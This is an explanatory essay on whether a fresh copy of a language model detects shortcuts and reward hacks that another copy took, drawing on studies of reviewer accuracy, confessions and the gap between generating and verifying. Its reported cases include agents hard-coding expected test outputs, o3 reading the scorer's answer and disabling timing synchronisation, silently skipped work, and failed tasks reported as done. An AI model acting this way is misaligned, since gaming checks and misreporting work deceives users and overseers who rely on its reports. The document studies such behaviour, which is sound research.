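# Can a fresh copy of an AI model catch the shortcuts another copy took?

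## What is a shortcut, and what is a fresh instance?

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit a program unsupervised. Coding agents sometimes make a task look finished when it is not. A common safeguard is to have a second copy of the same model check the work.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that totals an invoice, including discounts and tax. The project has one test for it, which checks that the total for a sample invoice is 118.40. The agent's first two attempts are a few cents off. On the third, it adds a line that returns 118.40 whenever the input is the sample invoice. The test passes, and the agent reports that the function works. The user then opens a new conversation with the same model, pastes in the code and asks whether it is fit to use. The model says it is not, because the function has a hard-coded answer for one invoice and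 still gets the others wrong.

This case is invented, but agents have used the same trick. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes agents that open the file of test cases, find the expected outputs and write code that returns them. The rejection is also believable, because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in its June 2025 post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that models disavow cheating strategies when asked. It is still unclear how much we can rely on the second conversation.

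### What two copies have in common

Training produces a fixed set of numbers, called weights, that the model uses in every conversation. An instance is a single conversation or agent running on those weights. Two instances of the same model share the same training, so they have the same knowledge and habits, and presumably many of the same blind spots.

Instances of the same model can differ in their context, which is all the text they can currently draw on, including their instructions, the user's request, files, command output and their own earlier answers. The worker on the invoice job has two failed attempts in its context, and the new instance has none. The length of the context also matters. Anthropic's *Best practices*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, warns that performance degrades as the context fills and that the model may start "forgetting" earlier instructions.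 Instances can also differ in their tools and permissions. Anthropic explains that a subagent in Claude Code, a helper that the main agent starts for a side task, has its own context, instructions, tools and permissions.

Instances can also differ by chance. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws from those probabilities at random, so two instances with identical contexts can diverge after a few words. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents a set of data-modelling tasks, each with an optional shortcut planted in it. The agents did not take the shortcut in 42.9% of runs, and the same agent took it in some runs but not in others with the same structure. Each run used freshly generated data, so sampling may not explain all of the variation. Still, a model that takes a shortcut once may well not take it the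 next time, and there is no reason to expect its verdicts to be more consistent.

"Fresh" describes only the conversation. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a new context as not automatically smarter but independent, with no prior approval to defend. That is true of the conversation, but both instances have the same weights, so they are not independent in that respect.

### Shortcuts, reward hacks and plain mistakes

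A shortcut is a way of appearing to complete a task without doing what the task asked. The hard-coded 118.40 is one. Others include deleting an awkward test, inventing a result, and leaving out the difficult part without mentioning it. A model can leave work out even when the task has no tests. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project based on reproducing a published paper. The model often skipped substantial parts and did not say so in its output.

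Reward hacking is narrower: it is shortcut-taking that exploits a flaw in how success is scored. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give a formal version. Let r\*(x, y) stand for what the developer actually wants from output y on task x, and r̃(x, y) for the score that training uses in its place, such as the share of tests passed. The difference between them is the proxy gap:

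Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that maximise r̃ while r\* gets worse. If both quantities run from 0 to 1, the invoice function has r̃ = 1 and r\* close to 0, so the gap, r\* − r̃, is nearly −1. Strictly, this definition applies only to training, because an agent working for a user receives no reward. METR accepts this but still uses the term, because it thinks the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and continued to do so afterwards.

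Researchers disagree about what counts as a reward hack. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* counts any edit to the test files, whether or not it raised the score, but doesn't count reading them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, separates tampering with the tests (weaker assertions, altered expected outputs, markers that skip a test) from writing code specialised to the tests that the agent can see. The invoice function is an example of specialised code.

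Prasad and colleagues look at whether the gain was genuine. In one of their tasks the agent must predict a number y for records that come from many sources, for instance different users:

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

An honest method can learn βᵀx from each record's 50 features x. The offset bₑ is specific to each source e and can't be predicted from the features. But the same sources appear in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent can estimate a source's offset by averaging its known values. This greatly improves the public score, but the improvement disappears on a hidden set with new sources. Across the two tasks of this general type, the median rise in prediction error from public to hidden data was 1.005 in runs that the judges called reward hacking and 0.012 in the rest. The judges could see the hidden scores, so this difference is evidence that their labels are coherent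 but doesn't independently confirm them.

The two approaches can give different results. For example, an agent that weakens a test and then writes a correct function has committed the act, even though its program works.

An ordinary mistake is different from a shortcut. If the agent had applied the tax before the discount without noticing, the function would be just as useless to the user, but the agent would not have taken a shortcut. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which evaluates AI judges of computer-use agents, has a category for this kind of mistake, in which the agent works coherently but misreads a parameter or a constraint. *FrogNano* (2026), about training a small coding agent, also separates failures of capability, timeouts and badly formatted submissions from reward hacking. It separately lists cases where the agent announces passing tests but its record contains no passing run. Such a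 claim need not exploit a flaw in the scoring, but it is still a shortcut if the agent is passing off unchecked work as checked.

The record often leaves unclear whether a model cheated deliberately or made a mistake. METR describes a task on which the agent wrongly assumed that the answers were stored within reach and wrote code to read them, though there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking, with some hesitation. On another task, the instructions allowed only a small set of operations, and models used forbidden ones, often getting a very high score. METR left that task out of its count because the models may have forgotten the rule. The Redwood Research essay also acknowledges that, in many of its own examples, it is unclear whether the fault lies in the model's alignment or its ability.

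Judges have the same trouble. Prasad and colleagues had two models label every run, and the two agreed 93.6% of the time overall. But on one task, where the data contained no pattern and the right response was to say so, one judge labeled 11.7% of runs as reward hacking and the other labeled 21.0%. Their κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.52 on that task and 0.872 overall. Any figure for how many shortcuts a reviewer catches depends on someone's list of the real ones, so when judges disagree this much about what belongs on the list, the figure is uncertain too.

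### Who reviews, and what they see

Here, the worker is the instance that did the job, the reviewer is whatever judges the job, and the artifact is the thing being judged, such as a code change, a document or a report.

| Arrangement | Reviewer | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Same-session review | The worker itself | The whole conversation: request, reasoning, failed attempts, its own claims, the artifact |
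| Fresh-instance review | A new instance of the same model | The artifact and whatever the user adds, but not the worker's conversation |
| Cross-model review | A different model | Often the same as a fresh instance; sometimes logs or test scores as well |

Each row covers set-ups that differ in small ways. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) splits same-session review by timing, with the model rating its work either in the same reply that produced it or in a later turn. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) splits fresh review by what the reviewer receives. One group of reviewers received only the artifact, and another also received the prompt that had produced it. In Anthropic's recommended set-up, which falls between those two, the reviewer sees the code change and a set of criteria but not the reasoning behind the change.

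A reviewer can catch only the shortcuts that show up in what it is given, however strict it is. If it has the code, it can see the line that returns 118.40. But if the user had also asked the agent to handle refunds and the agent had left them out without saying so, a reviewer with only the code would see a function that totals invoices. It would need the user's request to know that refunds are missing. To catch a false claim that the tests passed, it would need the record of the test run or permission to run the tests itself.

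Reviewers in research studies can get far more evidence than those in everyday use. Prasad and colleagues' judges received the agent's file activity, its calls to the scoring program, its final code and its written summary, along with the score on hidden data, which an ordinary user would not have. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were also among the workers. When a run by Claude Opus 4.6 was assessed, the Claude judge was therefore a fresh instance of the same model, while GPT-5.4 was a cross-model reviewer with the same evidence.

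Tests of reviewers also differ in where the artifact comes from. Khullar and colleagues call an evaluation on-policy when the model judges something it generated itself, and off-policy when the artifact came from elsewhere, even if the experimenters paste it into the conversation as though the model had written it. Many tests of reviewers are off-policy because a fixed set of examples is convenient, and many use planted errors. Song's experiment put five deliberate errors into each of 30 artifacts. This is a fair test of proofreading, but no worker in the experiment was trying to make unfinished work look finished, so the results apply to shortcuts only by analogy.

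### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 finished jobs, of which 50 contain a shortcut and 950 are sound. Its recall, the share of shortcuts it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of sound jobs it flags, is 10%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a shortcut | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

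The reviewer raises 135 flags and 40 of them are right, a precision of 30%. Someone who follows up every flag will find nothing wrong seven times in ten, which is tiresome and, after a few weeks, a reason to stop reading the flags. Shortcuts remain in 10 of the 865 accepted jobs, a little over 1%, compared with 5% of unreviewed jobs.

Precision depends heavily on how common shortcuts are to begin with. If p is the share of jobs that contain one, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

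precision = R·p / (R·p + F·(1 − p))

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs by an early version of OpenAI's o3 on one large set of tasks, and thought it might have missed some. At that rate, about 5% of the flags raised by the reviewer in the example would be correct. In Prasad and colleagues' baited tasks, where the judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of cases, 91% of the same reviewer's flags would be correct. Precision measured on a test where cheating is common is therefore a poor guide to precision in a workplace where it is rare.

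Some reviewers give a score instead of a verdict, such as 0 to 10 for how acceptable the work is, and leave the user to choose a cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more shortcuts but also rejects more sound work. AUROC measures the quality of the scoring independently of the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect scoring gives 1. The 1,000 jobs make 47,500 pairs of one sound job and one with a shortcut, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the reviewer ranks 42,750 of them correctly. A reviewer that only flags or accepts, with the rates above, has an AUROC of 0.85. Khullar and colleagues measured 0.99 for models rating code patches in a new context, but the bad patches contained ordinary errors rather than shortcuts. AUROC is useful for comparing reviewers, but it doesn't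 measure how many outputs a reviewer will flag.

To say that a reviewer catches shortcuts reliably, one needs to know both its recall and its false-alarm rate. A reviewer can have perfect recall by rejecting everything, or avoid all false alarms by accepting everything, which in the example would even make it correct on 95% of jobs. Real reviewers lean towards rejecting or accepting depending on how the user words the question. Anthropic cautions that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. METR found that both of its methods for detecting reward hacking, one of which used a model as the monitor, had very high false-positive rates, so people checked the flagged runs by hand.

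In the invoice example, the new instance saw one bad piece of code and rejected it. One catch in one attempt is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true recall anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Even 40 catches in 50 would leave a range of roughly 67% to 89%. The example provides no evidence about false alarms, because nobody showed the new instance a sound function to see whether it would reject that too. People also pass on the striking rejections, while a user whose new instance approved the same line probably never found out that it was bad.

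## Does a model condemn shortcuts that it takes itself?

A model often condemns a shortcut it took itself, provided that someone asks. Several models have cheated on a task and then conceded, when questioned, that the user would not have wanted it. Most of this evidence, though, comes from questioning the instance that cheated, in the same conversation. The narrower claim about copies is that a new instance, shown the result with no hint that anything is wrong, will reject a shortcut the same model took. No published experiment seems to test this cleanly.

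### Asking the worker about its own plan

The best-known result comes from METR's tests of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. On one task, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics chip, and a scoring program compared the routine's output with a known correct answer. o3 wrote code that searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. The code also switched off the synchronisation the scorer needed to time the chip, so the routine appeared to take almost no time.

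After o3 had produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it 10 times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks where it had cheated, it reliably answered yes.

The ten answers all concern one plan, so they show that o3's verdict on that plan was stable but very little about how often it would condemn its shortcuts in general. o3 said yes on some tasks, which shows that it does not say no merely because it is asked. But METR gives no figures for the same question about honest plans, and if o3 had disowned many of those too, its "no" would be weaker evidence that it had recognized a shortcut.

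o3 was judging a plan it had just produced, with the task and its own output still in its context, so this was not a test of a fresh instance either. A new instance with only the code would have less information and might not realise where the answer came from.

The "yes" answers could mean that o3 misread what the user wanted. METR suggests that models may see some tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. Human testers apparently did not see the tasks that way. They were paid more for better scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

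METR also tried to stop o3 from cheating by adding one of four instructions to the prompt for one task. It ran the model 20 times with each instruction and counted how often the first reply described a plan to cheat. Asking o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still cheated in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for that prompt could be from roughly 46% to 88%. METR thinks o3 could probably detect that the scenario was contrived, so o3 may behave differently when the stakes appear real.

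A larger experiment also supports this. Prasad and colleagues told half of their agents that a better score does not count if it depends on a leak or similar shortcut, and that they should drop any such method and report the problem. Cheating fell by only 6.2 percentage points, and most of the fall came from GPT-5.4, whose rate dropped by 24.4 points.

The rule had more effect on what the agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues paired runs of the same model on the same data, one with the rule and one without, and looked at 238 pairs in which the agent cheated both times. Without the rule, 9.7% of the agents explicitly questioned whether their method was valid, compared with 26.5% with it, but they still submitted the solution. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can condemn a shortcut and take it in the same conversation.

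In a smaller follow-up, each agent had to label every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure, give a reason, and discard any it marked invalid. Among agents that logged at least one experiment, 40 of 71 cheated, compared with 35 of 63 without the labels. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but requiring the labels didn't stop the cheating.

### Silence until asked

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay, describes something similar in his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models left flaws and cheating out of their reports but named them immediately when he asked.

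In one case, Greenblatt had several runs work in parallel on a task with a numerical score, then had a model merge their approaches and explain the differences. One approach scored much better than the others because it cheated blatantly. The merging model's summary included enough detail for a careful reader to work this out, but it did not flag the approach as suspect. Greenblatt wasted time having the model combine and tune the approaches. When he asked it about cheating, it immediately said that there was some.

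The merging case bears more directly on the claim about copies than METR's test does, because the merging model was reading work from other runs. (Greenblatt does not name the model, but he describes the case in his account of cheating by Opus 4.6.) The model recognised the cheating but went ahead with the merge it had been assigned, which is a reason to doubt that a second instance will report cheating without being asked.

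Another case concerns a dataset of multi-hop questions, which require the reader to find one fact in order to reach the next. For example, answering "In what year was the author of *Middlemarch* born?" requires first working out that the author is George Eliot. In the first version of Greenblatt's dataset, the questions gave away an intermediate answer of this kind, which defeats the purpose. When he asked the model to show him some of the data, it produced a well-formatted sample and implied that the quality was high. He then asked whether there were any issues, and it immediately named the problem. The leak may have been an ordinary mistake, but the model's silence about it resembles the merging case.

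Two more of his cases fit the definition of a shortcut better:

- A model ran an existing script to set up some new machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, and the model reported the task as done. When Greenblatt found that the machines did not work and asked about it, the model knew that the script had failed.
- Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can get on with other work while it waits for something. It wrote asynchronous versions of most functions and left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed, because the code they covered had not changed. Asked how things worked, the model did not mention the gap. Asked whether it had actually carried out the conversion, it said that it had not.

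The wording of the question mattered a good deal. Asking the model to show or describe the work brought out nothing, while asking about problems or completeness got a straight answer. But asking about problems also hints that there are some. Greenblatt once asked for a review for issues, and the model kept asking which issue he had in mind, although there was none. A hint alone can't explain the four cases above, since the model named a real and specific fault each time, but he doesn't report how often the same question produces a false alarm.

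All this is one user's experience, with no total from which to calculate a rate. Greenblatt says the behaviour is probably more common in his work because he gives these models unusually hard tasks that are difficult to check, often in long autonomous runs. He also doubts that a model's account of its own motives is worth much. When Opus 4.5 admitted that it had been looking for an excuse to stop work, he thought the admission was barely more informative than having another AI read the transcript.

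### Training a model to confess

If models admit to shortcuts when asked, a developer could ask every time and reward honest answers. Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). The model first answers the user as usual. The researchers then ask it for a confession, a separate report in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, states whether it followed each one in letter and spirit, and notes anything it was unsure about.

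In training, another model scores the confession for honesty alone. The score for the original answer does not change, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it rigged a test. The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn a good score for the confession. This is plausible for blatant violations but less so for subtle ones, because the scoring model must be able to tell an honest confession from a convincing cover-up.

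The researchers trained GPT-5-Thinking in this way and tested it in situations meant to provoke invented facts, ignored instructions, scheming and reward hacking. The model often confessed to faults it had hidden in its answer, and training modestly improved its honesty. OpenAI reported that, on average across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, not a share of violations. The model would have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of all cases, and to 22% if it broke them in a fifth. The figure also averages over several kinds of misbehaviour, so it doesn't show how often shortcuts in particular are caught.

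A confession is still same-session review, except that the worker is asked an unusually direct question. Even if it answers honestly, we don't know whether a fresh copy would spot the same fault from the finished work.

### Showing the shortcut to another instance

Jose and Stastny (2026) came close to testing this in *Shallow Beliefs*, although they were studying something else. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The instructions hinted that the model could cheat by exiting the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected results. They then showed a model cheating outputs from this training, either in the model's own turn, as if it had just written them, or as the work of another AI assistant. Each time they asked six questions, such as whether the output reflected good AI behaviour and whether its creators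 would be proud of it.

Two versions of Llama answered these questions, the ordinary model and one that had also been trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The second version approved of the cheating more, and the pattern was similar whether the output was presented as its own or as another AI's.

Neither version had yet been through the training that taught it to cheat, so neither was a copy of the worker. The experiment shows that earlier training can change a model's verdict on cheating, but it doesn't show whether a model that has learned to cheat still condemns it. The verdict also predicted later behaviour poorly. The more approving version learned to cheat sooner, after 10 to 15 training steps in nearly every run. But in the runs where the ordinary model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost 100% of the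 time by the end.

Prasad and colleagues came closest to testing whether a fresh copy of a model catches real shortcuts, as a by-product of labelling their data. They used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as judges, and each assessed 180 runs by other copies of itself.

| Worker | Runs that Claude Opus 4.6 called reward hacking | Runs that GPT-5.4 called reward hacking | Cheating runs in which the worker questioned its method |
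|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 133 of 180 | 141 of 180 | 27 of 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 of 180 | 92 of 180 | 17 of 88 |

(The last column covers only runs that both judges called reward hacking.)

Opus 4.6 condemned nearly three quarters of the runs by other copies of itself. It condemned 59 of 60 runs on each of the two tasks where the data held a usable shortcut, and 15 of 60 on the task where the data held no pattern. GPT-5.4 condemned somewhat more runs than Opus 4.6 did, whichever model had done the work. Prasad and colleagues tested whether judges were more lenient towards their own model family and found no significant effect.

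The workers were much less forthcoming. In the 132 runs by Opus 4.6 that both judges called reward hacking, the worker explicitly questioned its method in 27. In 41 it identified the shortcut but presented it as a success, and in 62 it mentioned only general worries about overfitting, where a solution might not work on new data. This comparison favors the judge, since the 132 runs include only ones it flagged. The judge was also explicitly asked for a verdict, while the workers under the basic prompt were not.

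A bigger problem with treating these figures as a test of fresh instances is that the judges' instructions named the shortcut planted in each task and defined reward hacking. The judges could also see the scores on the hidden data, and were told to count a run as reward hacking if the submitted code contained an exploit or if its performance on that data collapsed in the expected way. A new instance that receives a finished program from a user has none of this help. The figures show that Opus 4.6 could apply the researchers' definition to its own model's work, but not whether it would have objected without that definition.

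A clean test would not be technically difficult. It would start with shortcuts that the model took unprompted, and show each one to a new instance with the original request and a neutral question, such as whether the work is ready to use. It would include honest solutions to the same tasks to measure false alarms. It would also show the same outputs to the instance that produced them, in its original conversation, to check whether the new conversation made any difference.

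### Newer models

o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer the newest models from their developers, and some of their successors take fewer shortcuts. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for coding problems that have no honest solution, so that the right response is to say so. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.) *Reward Hacking* puts Mythos Preview at 37.5% with no warning and 20.0% with an instruction not to cheat, against 45.0% and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, the same instruction cut the rate for Mythos Preview from 13.3% to 3.8%. Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction than without it, at 31.6% against 24.0%.

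In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the system card for OpenAI's model as showing that it presents partial answers as complete and fabricates tool results much less often. The card also records more overconfident answers. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, he finds that Anthropic's model became more honest overall, especially when working as an agent.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims the best scores of any model so far on its automated behavioural audit, which runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic has widened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, but acknowledges that the testing still has limits. But the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also led Greenblatt to expect well-behaved models, and he suspects that Anthropic's tests cover long autonomous runs on very hard tasks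 less well than typical use.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often leading models cheat across 25 scenarios and found large differences. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which credits TechCrunch, the seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself.

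These figures measure how often models take shortcuts or report honestly. They don't show whether a new instance of Gemini 3.8 Flash would condemn the model's own cheating if a user showed it the cheating, or whether Astra would recognise the few shortcuts it takes. The second question is also becoming harder to study. At the rates Gray Swan found, collecting 50 real shortcuts to show to new instances would take about 80 runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 6,250 of Astra.

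## Why might a model judge work better than it does it?

A model can rig a test and then judge the rigging to be wrong because doing the work and judging it are separate computations, which can produce conflicting results even though they use the same weights.

### One set of weights, two jobs

Let θ stand for the weights. The worker takes an action a with probability

P_θ(a | x, h)

where x is the task and h is the history, the rest of the worker's context. The reviewer gives a verdict v with probability

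P_θ(v | y, q)

where y is the artifact and q is the review request. The bar means "given". The weights are the same in both lines, but everything after the bar is different.

In the invoice example, after two failed attempts, the worker might have a 60% chance of writing the line that returns 118.40, while the reviewer, a copy of the same model, might have a 95% chance of rejecting it. How often a model writes a line and how it answers a question about that line are consistent only as far as training has made them so.

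Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, described the two roles similarly. Their example was ChatGPT, which in September 2023 answered "what is 7+8" with 15 but answered "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. A model could seem perfectly consistent by approving everything, so they sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer or shuffled the answer options, which meant that guessing would score 50%. GPT-4's verdicts matched its answers 75.8% of the time across five tasks. The rate was 95.3% on general-knowledge questions and 52.0% on a task about which of two conflicting instructions takes priority.

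Training can make a model's answers and verdicts agree more often. Alpaca-30B, an open model, went from 60% to 93% consistency after being trained only on cases where its answer and its verdict agreed. This could help or hurt efforts to catch shortcuts, since a model can become consistent either by avoiding the shortcuts it would reject or by approving the ones it takes.

The history h can matter a great deal. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) examined three open models for a pattern of activity that tracks how badly a task is going, derived from everyday stories with no cheating in them. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, the pattern grew stronger over the turns before the model cheated. Weakening it moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, but weakening it further made the model interpret failing tests as passing. The link to cheating varies between models.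 In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure. A reviewer that receives only the finished code has no such run of failures in its context.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-evaluation gap (they call it the generation-verification gap) as the quality of the work after filtering by the reviewer's verdicts, minus its quality before:

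gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the worker, g is the reviewer and J is average quality. The reviewer gives each output a score û_g, and w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The filtered worker f[w(û_g)] is f with each output's probability multiplied by its weight, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model gains by filtering its own work.

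Take the 1,000 jobs from earlier as 1,000 attempts at a single task. Review raises the share of sound work from 95% to 98.8%, so the gap is 3.8 percentage points. More generally, if s is the share of sound work, R the reviewer's recall and F its false-positive rate,

quality after review = s(1 − F) / [s(1 − F) + (1 − s)(1 − R)]

If R equals F, the reviewer rejects good and bad work equally often, the formula reduces to s, and the gap is zero.

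The gap also depends on the worker. If only half of the jobs were sound, the same reviewer would raise quality from 50% to 81.8%, a gap of almost 32 points. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. That gives 77% for the careful worker and 64% for the careless one. (They do the division separately for each question and then average.)

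A positive gap shows only that R is greater than F, so the verdicts contain some information. Despite the name, it doesn't show that the model is a better judge than worker in any absolute sense. A worker that is right 95% of the time can benefit from a fairly poor reviewer.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) use the same quantity for accept-or-reject verdicts in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and call it verifier gain. They tested it by having models retry each problem until a reviewer accepted the answer, up to a limit of ten attempts. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

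### Three possible reasons

The obvious reason a model might judge work better than it does it is that checking is easier than producing. It takes a moment to see that a function contains a hard-coded answer, and perhaps an hour to write a function that handles every discount correctly. If this is the explanation, the worker takes the shortcut because it can't do the job.

The second possibility is that training taught the model to behave differently in the two roles. Developers train coding agents on tasks with automatic scores, so a shortcut that passed the tests would have earned a reward. If the same model also learned from examples of candid criticism, it would object as a reviewer to the shortcuts it takes as a worker. METR's view that models learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, fits this account.

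The worker may also never have considered whether its result was acceptable, because nobody asked it to. Its instructions were to make the function work, and the next step was always another edit. The reviewer is asked only whether the result is acceptable.

These accounts can all be partly right, but they predict different things:

| Suppose the gap exists because… | Worker must judge its plan before submitting | Same base model, different later training | Honest solution within easy reach |
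|---|---|---|---|
| checking is easier | It may admit failure, but still can't do the job | Gap changes only if ability does | Few shortcuts |
| training rewarded different things | Shortcuts continue | Gap appears or disappears | Shortcuts continue |
| nobody asked | Most shortcuts stop | Gap changes little | Shortcuts continue until someone asks |

The best test would give workers a task that they can do honestly but that also offers a tempting shortcut, and require half of them to judge their plan before submitting. If workers take shortcuts only because they can't do the task honestly, there would be few shortcuts in either half. If they take shortcuts because nobody asks them to judge their plan, shortcuts would largely disappear in the half that was asked. Shortcuts in both halves would point to training as the cause.

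### Is checking easier than producing?

In mathematics, checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check is quick. Researchers have reached different conclusions over the years about whether this is also true of language models, and their experiments concern honest errors, not shortcuts.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (OpenAI, 2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues compared three skills: writing an answer, telling whether an answer has flaws, and explaining the flaws. They trained one model on all three, mainly with summaries, so that knowledge it could use for one skill would be available for the others. To put the skills on a common scale, they had the model write two answers and pick the better one, based either on its own judgement of their quality or on how serious its criticisms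 of them were. Both methods beat picking at random, except on tasks the model couldn't do at all.

On summaries, the model was better at telling that an answer was flawed than at saying what was wrong, and larger models did not close this gap. On addition problems and a reading-comprehension task, it was better at saying what was wrong than at telling that the answer was flawed. According to the paper, evaluation is also not always easier than generation. For example, judging a proposal for dealing with climate change can raise economic questions as hard as the original one.

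A year later, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argued that models can produce things they do not understand. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote better answers than people but was worse at picking the right answer from a list. The models had the most trouble when the other options were subtly wrong. GPT-4 picked the right summary of an article 100% of the time against easy alternatives and 19% of the time against hard ones. But the paradox is about how models compare with people, and a model that judges worse than a person who writes equally well can still gain from reviewing its own work.

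Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had each model answer a question several times and then choose the best of its own answers. They compared its choice with an answer picked at random. In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, choosing gave no statistically significant improvement. On trivia, Llama-2 7B's score fell from 37.1% to 20.2% when it chose. But the non-significant results don't rule out a modest benefit, because one the size of Llama-2 70B's rise from 44.0% to 46.2% on school mathematics is hard to detect.

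Song and colleagues found that whether a model gains from checking its own work depends on the task and the model's size. In mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing, while medium and large ones improved if they reasoned before giving a score. A model that doesn't know the answer to a trivia question can hardly tell whether its guess is right, and on such questions four Qwen-2 models of different sizes all gained less than one percentage point, even though the largest answered 41% correctly.

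Their results on small sudoku puzzles were more surprising. Only the largest model, Qwen-2 72B, benefited from filtering its own answers, even though checking a completed grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. Filtering raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points, from 8.8% to about 26%, while the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked in training but very little sudoku. Filtering therefore doesn't help a model that can't carry out the check, even if the check is simple in theory.

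Lu and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 models and nine sets of problems. Reviewers again helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles and least where checking an answer took the same knowledge as finding it. Models gained least from reviewing their own answers, and the models that were best at solving problems did not gain more. A possible reason is that newer reasoning models already check themselves as they work, so they may have caught the mistakes they can catch before the review begins. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

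The trivia result needs some qualification. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and tested them throughout training. The models could reliably confirm a fact before they could recall it, but with enough training the two abilities usually converged. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real share prices and basketball scores, where they could recognise the right figure for some older, less documented events but not supply it.

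So a gap exists for facts that a model has half learned. The two studies also measure different things, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, while Song and colleagues used the model's own mistakes, which are probably the wrong answers it is most likely to accept.

Sometimes a model is worse at judging answers than at giving them. When Davidson and colleagues changed one of the invented facts and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well.

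### Why the gap narrows when work is hard to check

Reviewers often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found this in tests of 15 models on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. On harder problems, the reviewer's own solution was wrong more often, which led it to reject correct answers. Such errors were involved in 39.1% of the mistaken rejections on hard problems. When a reviewer has to solve the problem again, checking is no easier than doing the work, so the reviewer has the same limits as the worker.

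On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. On hard problems, this relationship was weak or absent, and using GPT-4o as the judge instead of a small open model made little difference.

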